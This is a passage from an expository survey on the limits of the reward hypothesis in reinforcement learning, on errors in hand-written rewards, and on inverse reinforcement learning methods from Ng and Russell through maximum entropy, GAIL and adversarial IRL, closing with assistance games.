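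When a suitable reward does exist, the procedure can be useful. Abel and colleagues tested it in a grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. They wanted the agent to be very cautious next to the fire, moving in a direction from which it can't slip into the flames and waiting for a lucky slip to make progress. Over 50 runs, an agent with the constructed reward quickly learned to do this, while an agent with the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire settled on slightly different behaviour.

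### Constraints

Many practical goals involve maximising one thing while keeping another within a limit. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Csaba Szepesvári (2020) mentions a government that wants to slow the spread of a virus while keeping the economy going, and a robot that must maintain a certain success rate while keeping its running costs low. Researchers model such problems as constrained Markov decision processes, in which the agent maximises one expected total while ensuring that others reach set levels.

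Goals like these can violate independence, as Bowling and colleagues show with a small example. A simpler example is a firm that wants to earn as much as it can, provided that it doesn't run short of emission permits on average.

- Plan A earns 1 and uses up the permits exactly.
- Plan B earns 3 and leaves the firm one permit short.
- Plan C earns nothing and leaves one permit spare.

The firm prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. Suppose the firm tosses a coin and follows plan C if it lands heads. If it plans to follow A on tails, it expects to earn 0.5 and have half a permit left over. If it plans to follow B on tails, it expects to earn 1.5 and use exactly all its permits. Both gambles respect the limit, so the firm now prefers the one with B. Adding the same chance of C to both plans has reversed its preference.

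Continuity fails too. Suppose plan D earns 0.5 and uses exactly the permits available. The firm then prefers A to D and D to B. Any gamble between A and B breaks the limit, however small the chance of B, so none is exactly as good as D.

A defender can say that this firm is confused. If the coin lands tails, its plan will leave it short, and it will wish it had chosen A. That seems right if the firm has one factory and one year. But a regulator might cap average emissions over hundreds of factories, and then the firm isn't confused to let a few of them exceed that level. The defender's best answer is that the outcome is then the total for all the factories, which the agent could track.

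Szepesvári shows what happens when a designer tries to merge the objectives into one reward anyway. In one case of the example, a machine starts on the left three times out of four and on the right otherwise, and only the first step counts. A machine that starts on the left can stay, which earns 0 on both measures, or move right, which earns +1 on the main measure and −1 on the second. A machine that starts on the right earns +1 on both. The second measure must average at least 0.

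If the machine always moves right, the second measure averages −½, which is too low. If it never moves, it stays within the limit but averages only ¼ on the main measure. It does best by moving a third of the time, which gives an average of ½ on the main measure and exactly 0 on the second.

Adding the two rewards, with a weight of λ on the second, makes moving right worth 1 − λ and staying worth 0. If λ is below 1, the machine always moves, and if λ is above 1, it never does. If λ is 1, both choices are worth the same, and the reward does not favour moving a third of the time over always moving, so no fixed weight produces the right behaviour. In an ordinary Markov decision process this problem would never come up, because there is always a policy that involves no chance and is optimal from every starting point.

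Szepesvári's remedy is to keep adjusting the weight while the agent learns. This reuses many of the methods for single rewards, which Szepesvári takes as a reason to study single rewards first, even though the reward hypothesis looks too narrow for problems with constraints.

### Fairness, priorities and risk

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, look for general rules about which goals a Markov reward can express. They count a reward as expressing a task only if it ranks every policy correctly, including bad policies and those that act partly at random. Like Pitis, they reason that a learning algorithm seldom finds the best policy, so the reward has to rank the others correctly too.

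Skalse and Abate's first theorem covers agents with several rewards and a rule for combining the expected totals. If any single Markov reward reproduces the rule's ranking of policies, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too. The proof again relies on expected total reward being linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. They compare the theorem to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which gives conditions under which a group's utility has to be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

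Most rules that people care about are not weighted sums. Suppose a parent has ten sweets for two children and wants the child with fewer sweets to have as many as possible. The best split is five each. If a sweet earns the same reward whichever child gets it, every split earns the same total. If one child's sweets earn more, giving that child all ten earns the most.

Memory can solve this version. If the state includes how many sweets each child has, the designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the smaller share grows, and an even split then earns the most. But memory doesn't solve the problem for Skalse and Abate's rule, which compares *expected* shares. Suppose there is only one sweet, and the parent would rather toss a coin for it than hand it to either child. With a toss, each child's expected share is half a sweet, whereas without one, one child's expected share is zero. This preference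 violates the independence axiom. The parent is indifferent about which child gets the sweet, so the axiom implies that a gamble between the two outcomes should be no better than either.

A defender can reply that "the second child got it after a fair toss" and "the second child just got it" are different outcomes. Once the history includes the toss, the parent's preferences fit the axioms again. I think most parents would accept this description of what they want.

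 The trouble is that if defenders may redescribe outcomes until the axioms hold, no goal could ever count against the hypothesis.

Skalse and Abate's theorem assumes that all the rewards share one discount factor. Pitis, Bailey and Ba showed in 2022 that when the discount factors differ, even a plain sum of rewards can be impossible to write as a single Markov reward. Suppose an agent serves a patient aim with a discount factor of 0.9 and an impatient one with 0.5, and at each step must choose between 2 for the patient aim and 3 for the impatient one. At the first step, the impatient aim's 3 is worth more. One step later, it is worth only 1.5, while the patient aim's 2 is worth 1.8, so the agent should switch. Each aim has its own Markov reward, but to serve both, the agent has to keep track of time.

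A strict priority is another rule that isn't a weighted sum. A hospital might want its delivery robot to minimise injuries first, and to consider speed only when two policies are equally safe. This breaks continuity, because no saving in time makes up for even a tiny extra chance of injury. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* builds on a 1950s theorem by Hausner that drops the continuity assumption. Each outcome gets a list of numbers instead of a single utility, and we compare the lists entry by entry, going on to the next entry only if the earlier ones tie.

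In practice a single reward can often imitate a strict priority. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest nonzero difference in safety between them. If that difference is one injury in a million trips, and the time per trip never varies by more than an hour, then any weight above 60 million minutes per injury ranks the policies correctly. Skalse and Abate's impossibility result depends on also ranking policies that act at random, which can differ in safety by arbitrarily little. Strict priorities are also odd in that speed would hardly ever affect the robot's choice, since two policies are almost never equally safe.

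Skalse and Abate's second theorem is about risk. A utility can allow for caution in a single gamble, as the previous section explained, but over many steps a cautious utility is usually not a sum of Markov rewards. If utility is the square root of total winnings, the first pound raises it by 1 and the hundredth by about 0.05, so the reward for a pound depends on how much the agent has already won. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable histories the same way, their returns differ only in zero point and unit. This rules out all the standard formulas for risk aversion, because they preserve the ranking of histories but change more than the zero point and unit.

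The word "conceivable" matters here. In an environment where no two routes lead to the same state, the current state determines the whole past, so a reward can express as much caution as the designer wants. Skalse and Abate set this case aside because the designer would have to know the environment in detail, and the reward wouldn't carry over to another one.

Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent scored on its average total minus a penalty for variance. The agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses to add 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of what it received always gives a total of 1. If the penalty is 3 times the variance, always choosing 1 scores 0.75 and choosing the opposite scores 1, so the agent has to remember what it received to get the higher score. Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to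 temporal γ-indifference and note that a larger state fixes it.

A larger state does fix the best policy in this example, but a variance penalty also violates independence. With the same penalty, the agent prefers a sure 1 to a sure 0. If each is mixed half and half with a sure 0, the first becomes an even chance of 1, which scores −0.25, and the second remains a sure 0, which scores 0. The agent now prefers the second, so it turns down a chance of winning 1 even though it could lose nothing. This counts against variance penalties as a way of stating goals more than against the reward hypothesis.

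Peter Vamplew and colleagues made a wider case against using a single number as the reward in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), a reply to "Reward is enough". According to Skalse and Abate, Vamplew and colleagues argue from biology and from considerations such as safety that agents with several rewards are a better foundation for general intelligence. This is a claim about what works best, so it could be right even if every goal could be written as a scalar reward.

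### Keeping options open

Some instructions concern what the agent *could* do. Skalse and Abate give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent doesn't have to return, but it must never make returning impossible. They call such tasks modal, after the philosophers' term for facts about what is possible or necessary.

In any one environment, an ordinary reward can express a modal task. For a robot in a particular house, the designer can list the rooms whose doors lock from the outside and penalize the robot for entering them, but the list would be wrong in a different house. Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward gives the right ranking in every environment unless the modal part of the task makes no difference. They think this defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let designers set tasks in environments they haven't mapped.

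A modal goal isn't a preference over histories, so it falls outside Bowling and colleagues' framework. If the robot enters a room and never tries the door, its history can be the same whether or not the door has locked. A defender of the hypothesis could widen the history to include what the designer knows about the doors, but somebody still has to find that out. The goal is sensible because a simulator may understate how dangerous a place is, so a robot that has learned to avoid places it can't easily leave may be safer in the real world than one that has learned to avoid only the harm itself.

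### Values that cannot be compared

The objection to completeness is older than reinforcement learning. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves had doubts about the axiom. The economist Robert Aumann argued in 1962 that a rational person may be unable to rank two options, and that forcing them to choose then goes against their rationality. More recently, the philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that some values can't be compared.

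Being unable to compare two options is different from liking them equally. Someone torn between working as a teacher and working as a lawyer would usually still be torn if the law firm offered another £10 a year. If they had liked the jobs equally, the extra £10 would have led them to choose the law job.

Drago and colleagues bring this into machine learning. Usually, to learn a reward from comparisons, researchers ask a person which of two recorded attempts at a task is better, and they often throw away the pairs that the person can't decide on. Drago and colleagues keep these pairs and add "incomparable" as a separate answer. A driver who can't choose between a fast journey and a safe one has shown that the two aims conflict. Drago and colleagues assume that a person has a separate utility for each aim and clearly prefers one attempt only when it is better on all of them.

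This represents the person more accurately but makes learning harder. There is now a set of policies that no other policy beats on every aim, rather than a single best policy. The designer also has to specify the number of aims in advance, because finding the smallest number that fits is computationally intractable in general.

Fitting is also harder. For ordinary comparisons, researchers can choose a model whose error is convex, which means roughly that it has one valley and going downhill leads to the bottom. Drago and colleagues prove that no reasonable model with an "incomparable" answer has this property. "Incomparable" should be very likely when the first attempt is much faster and much less safe than the second, and equally likely when it is much slower and much safer. Halfway between these cases, the attempts are equal on both aims, so "equally good" should be more likely than "incomparable".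 The error for "incomparable" is therefore low at both ends and higher in the middle, which is impossible for a convex function.

### What the replies cost

The most common reply to all these examples is to enlarge the state. The party guest and the robot circling the grid each need to remember one fact. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* recommends using the test for expressibility to detect when a state leaves out something the task requires.

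As with Pitis's method, the number of states can become unmanageable. Four states and three actions allow 12 possible steps, and so about 62 billion ten-step histories. Researchers have looked for compromises between rewards that depend only on the current state and rewards that depend on the full history. Reward machines, for example, add a small memory that records only how far the task has progressed, but someone still has to decide which facts to record. Abel and colleagues add that a reward is supposed to measure the immediate worth of something, like the price of a solar panel, and that a reward that depends on the full history no longer does.

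For goals that break the four older axioms, defenders can say instead that the goal is incoherent. This reply is persuasive for the variance penalty and for a firm with one factory, but much less so for someone who can't rank justice against mercy. It also narrows the hypothesis from all goals to those that meet certain standards of rationality.

### Richer ways of stating goals

If rewards can't express every goal, designers could use a richer language. Abel and Ho compare several such languages by what they can express and how easy they are to compute with. Markov rewards are appealing in large part because they allow dynamic programming, the step-by-step calculation of values that the first section used for the two-way choice. The table shows part of the comparison.

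| Goal language | Allows dynamic programming | Expresses more than Markov reward |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | yes | – |
| Average reward per step | yes | yes |
| Risk-sensitive objectives | yes | yes |
| Constraints | yes | yes |
| Strict priorities | no | yes |
| "Good enough" thresholds | unknown | yes |
| Temporal logic (rules such as "always" and "until") | yes | yes, including patterns over time |
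| Programs that output rewards | varies | yes, including timing |

Some entries in the table depend on definitions. The table counts average reward as more expressive, but Bowling and colleagues' theorem already covers it because they let the discount factor equal 1. Constraints allow dynamic programming only with an addition, since Szepesvári's machine also needs a weight that keeps changing. Even so, the table makes it hard to argue that engineers must choose between Markov rewards and goals they can't compute with.

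Abel and Ho also observe that two statements of the same goal can differ in usefulness. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" recommend much the same behaviour, but the second is easier to plan from, because a dish is a better starting point than a list of restaurants to avoid. So even a goal that can be written as a scalar reward might be better stated another way.

Part of the dispute would end if both sides said what they count as a goal. The hypothesis holds for any single deterministic policy and for preferences that meet the five axioms, but not for every ranking of policies. The remaining disagreement is about whether a reasonable person could have a goal that violates one of the four older axioms and keep it after understanding the consequences. Goals that involve incomparable values are the strongest candidates, because redescribing the outcomes doesn't make them easier to rank.

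For engineers, it is more useful to know how much an agent loses by pursuing the scalar reward nearest to a goal that no scalar reward can express. In Szepesvári's example, a machine that follows a single reward and reliably respects the limit earns ¼, while a constrained machine earns ½. Skalse and Abate leave open how large the loss can be in general.

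## The case for learning the reward from demonstrations

Even if some reward expresses a goal perfectly, someone still has to find it. People who favour IRL argue that designers are bad at writing rewards and that showing a task is usually easier. They also argue that a machine learns more from a demonstration by inferring the reward behind it than by copying the actions.

### Errors in hand-written rewards

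Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward only what they want achieved. Few follow this advice, because an agent that gets 1 for success and 0 otherwise may go a long time without succeeding, and until then it has nothing to learn from. Instead, designers add rewards for progress and keep adjusting them until the agent behaves as they want. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. An earlier study of self-driving research, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), found that trial and error was also used in all eight papers whose authors described their process. Only one of the ten papers it examined fully stated the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions for stopping.

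Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design a reward for a simple game. Most were PhD students, and all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. In the game, an agent moves around a small grid for 200 steps, with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to be hungry for as few steps as possible. Participants chose four rewards, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

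One correct reward gives 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step. But 16 of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in some layouts. Most rewards worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but many of them failed when the two were in opposite corners. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. The best policy for that reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. Drinking earns 0.3 on most steps, whereas an agent that gets thirsty on the way to the food loses 1 per step until it gets back to the water.

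This participant scored each situation by how good it was, as did 83% of the group. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues regard this way of scoring as the main cause of the faulty rewards.

They also found that people unintentionally fit rewards to a particular learning algorithm. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. In one case, an algorithm scored about 138,000 when trained on the rejected reward and about 1,000 when trained on the submitted one. In a separate computer experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them did at the task, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation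 of 0.07.

The study covers one small game with a correct reward that takes one line to write. Nearly all the participants (97%) added to that reward, although every available algorithm could learn from it unchanged. So a defender of hand-written rewards could conclude that designers need better training or tools. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), for example, introduces a measure of how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences.

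That answer is weaker for tasks with no one-line reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of highway driving. Drivers care about their distance from the car in front, the kerb and pedestrians, and about their speed, their lane and how often they change lanes. A reward needs an exact weight for each. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, but did not believe they could write down a reward for driving well. They point out that people teach teenagers to drive by demonstrating, rather than by reciting a reward function.

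### Why infer a reward at all

A learner could copy the demonstrations instead of inferring a reward from them. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) distinguishes copying, which is about "how" an expert solves a task, from IRL, which is about "why". The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem of IRL in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms for it in 2000. They argued that reinforcement learning presupposes that a reward is a more "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task than a policy is (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

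A reward can be more succinct than a policy. In one of Abbeel and Ng's test environments, a grid of 128 by 128 squares, a policy has to give an action for each of 16,384 squares. The reward takes only 64 numbers, one for each large block of squares, and about nine in ten of these are zero. A reward can also be more robust than a recording of an expert's actions. A car that replayed an expert's steering on a highway would soon crash because the traffic is different every time, whereas a reward for keeping a safe distance applies to any traffic.

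Ng and Russell called this a presupposition, and it isn't true of every task. A reward is short partly because it leaves a lot out. To act on it, the agent has to know or learn how the world works and then solve a planning problem that may be very hard. For some tasks the policy is the shorter description. "Turn the heating on below 19 degrees" is much simpler than the trade-off between comfort and fuel bills that would justify it. A reward transfers well only if the learner has inferred the right one, and usually many rewards fit the same behaviour.

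Russell also had a scientific motive. Biologists have modelled foraging bees and singing birds as reinforcement learners (McGill University lecture slides, 2024), but nobody can observe a bee's reward. Copying an animal's policy would not help these biologists, because they want to know its reward.

Engineers and economists had been asking similar questions for decades. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked when a given controller is best for some cost function, and solved the problem for linear systems with a single input. In 1987 the economist John Rust inferred a bus company's costs from its decisions about when to replace engines.

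Like Ng and Russell, economists infer preferences because preferences carry over to new circumstances. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that its records contain little evidence of how people would behave under a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated Danish car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax, then simulated other taxes. In the simulation, a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol made most citizens better off, raised more revenue and cut emissions. A model that only summarised past behaviour could not have made this prediction, though the prediction is only as accurate as the estimated preferences.

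### Ng and Russell's linear programme

Ng and Russell began with the simplest case, in which the learner knows how the environment works and the demonstrator always acts optimally. Every observed action must then be at least as good as the alternatives. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Oh) derives the resulting condition on the reward. If the reward depends only on the current state, it is the same whichever action the demonstrator takes, so it cancels out of the comparison. The next state must therefore be worth at least as much, on average, after the observed action as after any other.

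The value of a state is a weighted sum of future rewards, so the condition is a set of linear inequalities:

(P* − P)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R is the unknown list of rewards, one for each state. P* holds the probabilities of moving between states under the observed actions, and P holds the probabilities under some alternative. Multiplying R by (I − γP*)⁻¹ turns rewards into values. Linear programming can find an R that satisfies all the inequalities, much as Abel and colleagues used it to find a reward for a given set of acceptable policies.

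A reward of 0 everywhere always satisfies these constraints, because it makes every action optimal. Ng and Russell therefore chose among the solutions. Their programme finds the reward that maximises the gap between the observed actions and the alternatives, minus a penalty of λ times the total size of the rewards (Brown University, 2024). The penalty favours solutions with few non-zero rewards, and a cap keeps the rewards from growing without limit.

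A version of this for the two-way choice from the first section shows how much the result depends on the penalty and the cap. Going left earns a immediately, going right earns b one step later, and the demonstrator always goes right. The gap is γb − a. With γ = 0.9, rewards capped at 2 in either direction, and no penalty, the programme returns b = 2 and a = −2. The true rewards were b = 2 and a = 1, so the programme has turned a small reward for going left into a punishment.

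With a penalty, each unit of b adds 0.9 to the gap and each unit subtracted from a adds 1, while either change adds λ to the penalty. If λ is between 0.9 and 1, the programme sets b to 0 and leaves a at −2, as if the demonstrator cared only about avoiding the left. If λ is above 1, both rewards are 0. The demonstrations are the same in each case. Brown University describes the algorithm as not very practical or efficient, but an important first step.

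### Matching the expert's results

Abbeel and Ng observed that a learner can do as well as the expert without finding the expert's reward. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as, in a driving task, whether the car has just hit another or is in the middle lane. The learner doesn't know the weights w. For each policy π, let μ(π) be the list of expected discounted totals of the features. The value of the policy is then w·μ(π), the sum of each total times its weight.

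If a learner's feature totals are close to the expert's, its value must be close too. Suppose that the weights, ignoring their signs, add up to at most 1, and every one of the learner's totals is within 0.01 of the expert's. Then the learner's value is within 0.01 of the expert's, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng state this with the overall distance between the two lists:

|w·μ(π) − w·μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε

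when the length of w is at most 1 and the distance between the lists is at most ε. So the learner only has to match the totals. The algorithm for doing so goes as follows:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, train the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

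For example, a random first policy might crash constantly, so the weights that best separate it from the expert would punish collisions. The next policy might avoid collisions by crawling along, so the weights would then favour speed as well. When the algorithm stops, no weights make the expert better than the whole collection by more than ε. The designer can then test the policies and pick one, or have the agent choose one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring its average totals close to the expert's. (This could mean driving recklessly on some days and timidly on others, which a weighted sum of features can't distinguish from driving well.)

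Abbeel and Ng prove that the algorithm stops after a limited number of rounds, and that it needs at most

m = 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations, where k is the number of features and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With 10 features, a discount factor of 0.9, a 5% chance of failure and an ε of 1, which is a tenth of the highest possible total, this comes to about 12,000 demonstrations. The figure is a worst case, and it doesn't grow with the number of states. If the expert's reward isn't quite a weighted sum of the features, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest error.

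The guarantee doesn't require the expert to be optimal. A learner that matches a mediocre driver's totals will do about as well as that driver. But part of the original argument for IRL doesn't apply to this method. Abbeel and Ng say that the algorithm may not recover the true reward, so the guarantee covers only the environment in which the expert gave the demonstrations. The designer also has to choose the features. If the list leaves out pedestrians, the learner can match the expert on every feature and still run people over.

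### Demonstrators who don't always choose the best

Suppose that commuters in a town have three routes to work.

| Route | Minutes | Hills | Share of drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 58% |
| B | 8 | 1 | 21% |
| C | 12 | 0 | 21% |

We want to know how much the drivers dislike each extra minute and each hill. If every driver had the same reward and always chose the best route, all three routes would have to be equally good. But A and C are equally good only if drivers don't mind extra minutes, and in that case A and B are equally good only if they don't mind hills either. Assuming perfect choice therefore implies that the drivers care about neither time nor hills.

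Brian Ziebart and colleagues made a similar complaint about maximum-margin methods. According to Rawat and Rust, they objected that these methods treat the demonstration as clearly the best option, even though real demonstrations are noisy and the features always miss something the expert cared about.

Later methods use a more forgiving behavioural model, Boltzmann rationality, in which better options are exponentially more likely but people sometimes choose worse ones. The probability of a route is proportional to exp(reward), so

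P(A) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B) + exp(R_C)).

The ratio between the shares of two routes then depends only on the difference between their rewards. Route A is about 2.7 times as popular as route C, and exp(1) is about 2.7, so A's reward must be higher by 1. C takes two minutes longer, so each minute lowers the reward by 0.5. A's reward is also 1 higher than B's. B is two minutes faster than A, which raises its reward by 1, so the hill must lower it by 2. Drivers would therefore drive 4 extra minutes to avoid a hill. The rewards are −5 for A and −6 for the other two, and putting these into the formula gives back the shares of 58%, 21% and 21%.

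Suppose the town digs a tunnel through the hill. Route B's reward rises to −4, and the model predicts that 67% of drivers will take it, with 24% on A and 9% on C. A copied policy would still send 21% along B. This is the kind of transfer that Ng and Russell had in mind, but it works only if the drivers dislike hills. If they avoid B because it passes a school, the tunnel will make no difference.

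In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir used this behavioural model to develop Bayesian IRL, which starts with a probability for each possible reward and updates it after each observed action. Suppose we know that each minute reduces the reward by 0.5, and think it equally likely that each hill reduces it by 2 or has no effect. If hills reduce the reward by 2, 58% of drivers take A. If hills have no effect, only 24% do, by the same calculation as for the tunnel. Seeing one driver take A therefore raises the probability that hills reduce the reward from 50% to 70%. The probability rises to 85% after a second driver takes A, then falls to 64% if a third takes B.

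There are too many possible rewards to list, so Ramachandran and Amir draw a random sample in which more probable rewards appear more often. The output is a range of plausible rewards instead of just one. They also show that Ng and Russell's widest-margin method amounts to picking the most probable reward, given a prior belief that most rewards are close to zero.

### Maximum entropy

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues reached nearly the same formula from a different starting point and applied it to the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Like Abbeel and Ng, they wanted a policy that matches the demonstrator's feature totals, but many policies may do so. For example, if we had recorded only the average journey time of 10 minutes, we could match it by sending everyone along A, or half along B and half along C, or a third along each.

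Their rule is to choose the policy with the greatest entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread. Here, that policy takes each of the three routes with probability one third. Any other choice would build in a pattern that the data don't support, such as a dislike of route A. When the features include hills as well as minutes, the policy with the greatest entropy has probabilities proportional to exp(reward). The amounts that each minute and each hill subtract from the reward are the Lagrange multipliers that make the averages match.

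These are also the costs that make the observed choices most probable. If f is the list of features of a route and f̄ is its average over the demonstrations, the log-likelihood per driver is

L(w) = w·f̄ − log Σ exp(w·f),

with the sum running over all the routes. Its slope with respect to each weight turns out to be very simple:

slope = observed average of the feature − average that the model expects.

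To fit the model, we can start with both costs at 0. The model then predicts that a third of drivers take each route, for an average of 10 minutes and 0.33 hills. The real drivers average 10 minutes and 0.21 hills. The minutes already match, so the first step raises only the cost of a hill, say to 1. The model now predicts that 42% take A, 16% take B and 42% take C, for an average of 10.5 minutes and 0.16 hills. The real drivers are faster and climb more hills, so the next step raises the cost of a minute and slightly lowers the cost of a hill. L has only one peak, so small enough steps lead to the costs of 0.5 and 2 that we found earlier.

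Real drivers choose at every junction, and listing every route through a city would take too long. The algorithm therefore works backwards from the destination and calculates a "soft" value for each state:

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the reward for action a plus the discounted expected V of the next state. The probability of the action is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). The algorithm then works forwards to calculate how often this policy would encounter each feature, compares the result with the demonstrations and adjusts the weights. It repeats both passes after every adjustment, and it needs a list of all the states and the probabilities of moving between them.

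The soft values matter because they take account of how many good options lie ahead. Suppose three equally good roads lead to work. Going left at the first junction leads to one of them, and going right leads to a second junction where the other two begin. The original Bayesian method uses ordinary values, under which left and right are equally good, so it predicts that half the drivers go left and a quarter take each of the other roads. With soft values, going right is worth log 2 more than going left, so the prediction is that a third of the drivers take each road. This prediction is better if the three roads are distinct. If the two on the right differ only by a bend, drivers probably think of them as one road, and the original method's prediction is better.

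The 2008 version counted randomness in the environment as part of the entropy, which biased the model towards taking risks when the results of actions were uncertain. Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 with maximum causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices.

### The same model in economics

Economists had used this model since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, finds it remarkable that the two communities worked on "exactly the same probabilistic model under different names". Daniel McFadden had derived the formula for single choices in 1973, and Rust extended it to sequences of choices in the 1987 study of bus engines.

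In the economists' version, people always choose the best option, but the researcher can't see all their reasons. The reward for an action is r(s, a) + ε(a), where the person knows ε(a) and the researcher doesn't. If the ε(a) terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities and soft values are exactly those of maximum causal entropy. Rawat and Rust admit that economists make these assumptions largely to keep the calculations manageable.

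So one formula has several interpretations. An economist would say that the 21% of drivers on route B had reasons that the data leave out, such as an errand at the top of the hill. Bayesian IRL treats their choice as a mistake, and maximum entropy treats it as variation that the features don't explain. The estimated rewards are the same in each case, but the interpretation matters if a navigation app uses them to direct drivers. Sending those drivers along A would help them if they had made a mistake, but get in their way if they had errands.

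The two fields also estimate the model in similar ways. Rust's algorithm, like Ziebart's, has an outer loop that adjusts the parameters and an inner loop that solves the whole planning problem for each new guess. In 1993, the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a shortcut, which was to estimate the choice probabilities directly from the data first. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a researcher can then use these probabilities to solve one set of linear equations per feature and one more for the hidden part, and fit the weights without any more planning. However, errors in the estimated probabilities carry over to the weights. Rawat and Rust say that Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) have combined this shortcut with a standard reinforcement learning method, so that the researcher no longer needs a model of how the environment works.

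### Neural networks and adversarial training

The methods so far rely on someone to choose the features, and most need to solve a planning problem many times. Guided cost learning, which Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced in 2016, relaxes both requirements. It replaces the weighted sum with a neural network, so the designer no longer has to supply the features. After each change to the reward, the learner improves its policy a little instead of planning from scratch. Because the policy lags behind the reward, it produces some paths too often and others too rarely, and the algorithm corrects for this by reweighting them. If the policy produces a path twice as often as it should, each instance counts half. The slope is still observed features minus expected ones, but the expectation now comes from samples.

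Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), by Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon (2016), trains two networks against each other. One, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a given state and action came from the expert and not from the learner. The other is the learner's policy, which gets a higher reward the more its behaviour looks like the expert's to the discriminator. For any policy, the best possible discriminator is

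D(s, a) = d_expert / (d_expert + d_learner),

where d is the discounted number of times that each of them takes action a in state s. If the learner matches the expert perfectly, D is one half everywhere. At that point it contains no information about what the expert wanted. GAIL is therefore a way to copy behaviour that uses a temporary reward during training, and Rawat and Rust warn that this reward is tied to the training environment and can fail in a new one.

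Adversarial IRL, by Justin Fu and colleagues (2018), tries to recover a reward that the learner can keep. It builds the discriminator from a score with two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here s′ is the next state. After training, g is the estimated reward. The h terms capture whatever depends on the particular environment. Over a whole run they cancel out, except for one term that depends only on the starting state, so they can't change which behaviour is best.

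Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward up to a constant, but only for cases where the result of each action is certain and the reward depends on the state alone. Rawat and Rust object that these conditions rarely hold in economics, where the question is often how much an action costs. They describe a way round the problem by Lee and colleagues (2026), who studied readers of serial fiction deciding whether to pay for the next chapter. Lee and colleagues assumed that a reader who stops reading gets a reward of 0 from then on. With that value fixed, they could work out the rewards for reading on, including how they depend on the chapter's text.

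## The case for treating demonstrations as evidence under uncertainty

Most of the methods in the last section end with a single reward, which the machine then maximises. If that reward is wrong, the machine has no reason to stop, because its actions still score well under that reward. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that a machine should work to increase a person's reward while remaining uncertain what that reward is. A demonstration is then evidence about the reward, as are corrections, written instructions and attempts to switch the machine off. Bayesian IRL already kept a range of plausible rewards. Russell and Hadfield-Menell add that the machine has to act while still uncertain, and that the person knows it is learning.

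### Assistance games

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) found two faults in the plan of inferring people's reward from their behaviour and giving it to a robot. The first, which is easy to fix, is that the robot would adopt the reward as its own. If it infers from people's behaviour in the morning that they want coffee, it should help them get coffee, not start wanting coffee itself. The second is that efficient behaviour teaches poorly. Someone who quickly makes a cup of coffee doesn't show the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long.

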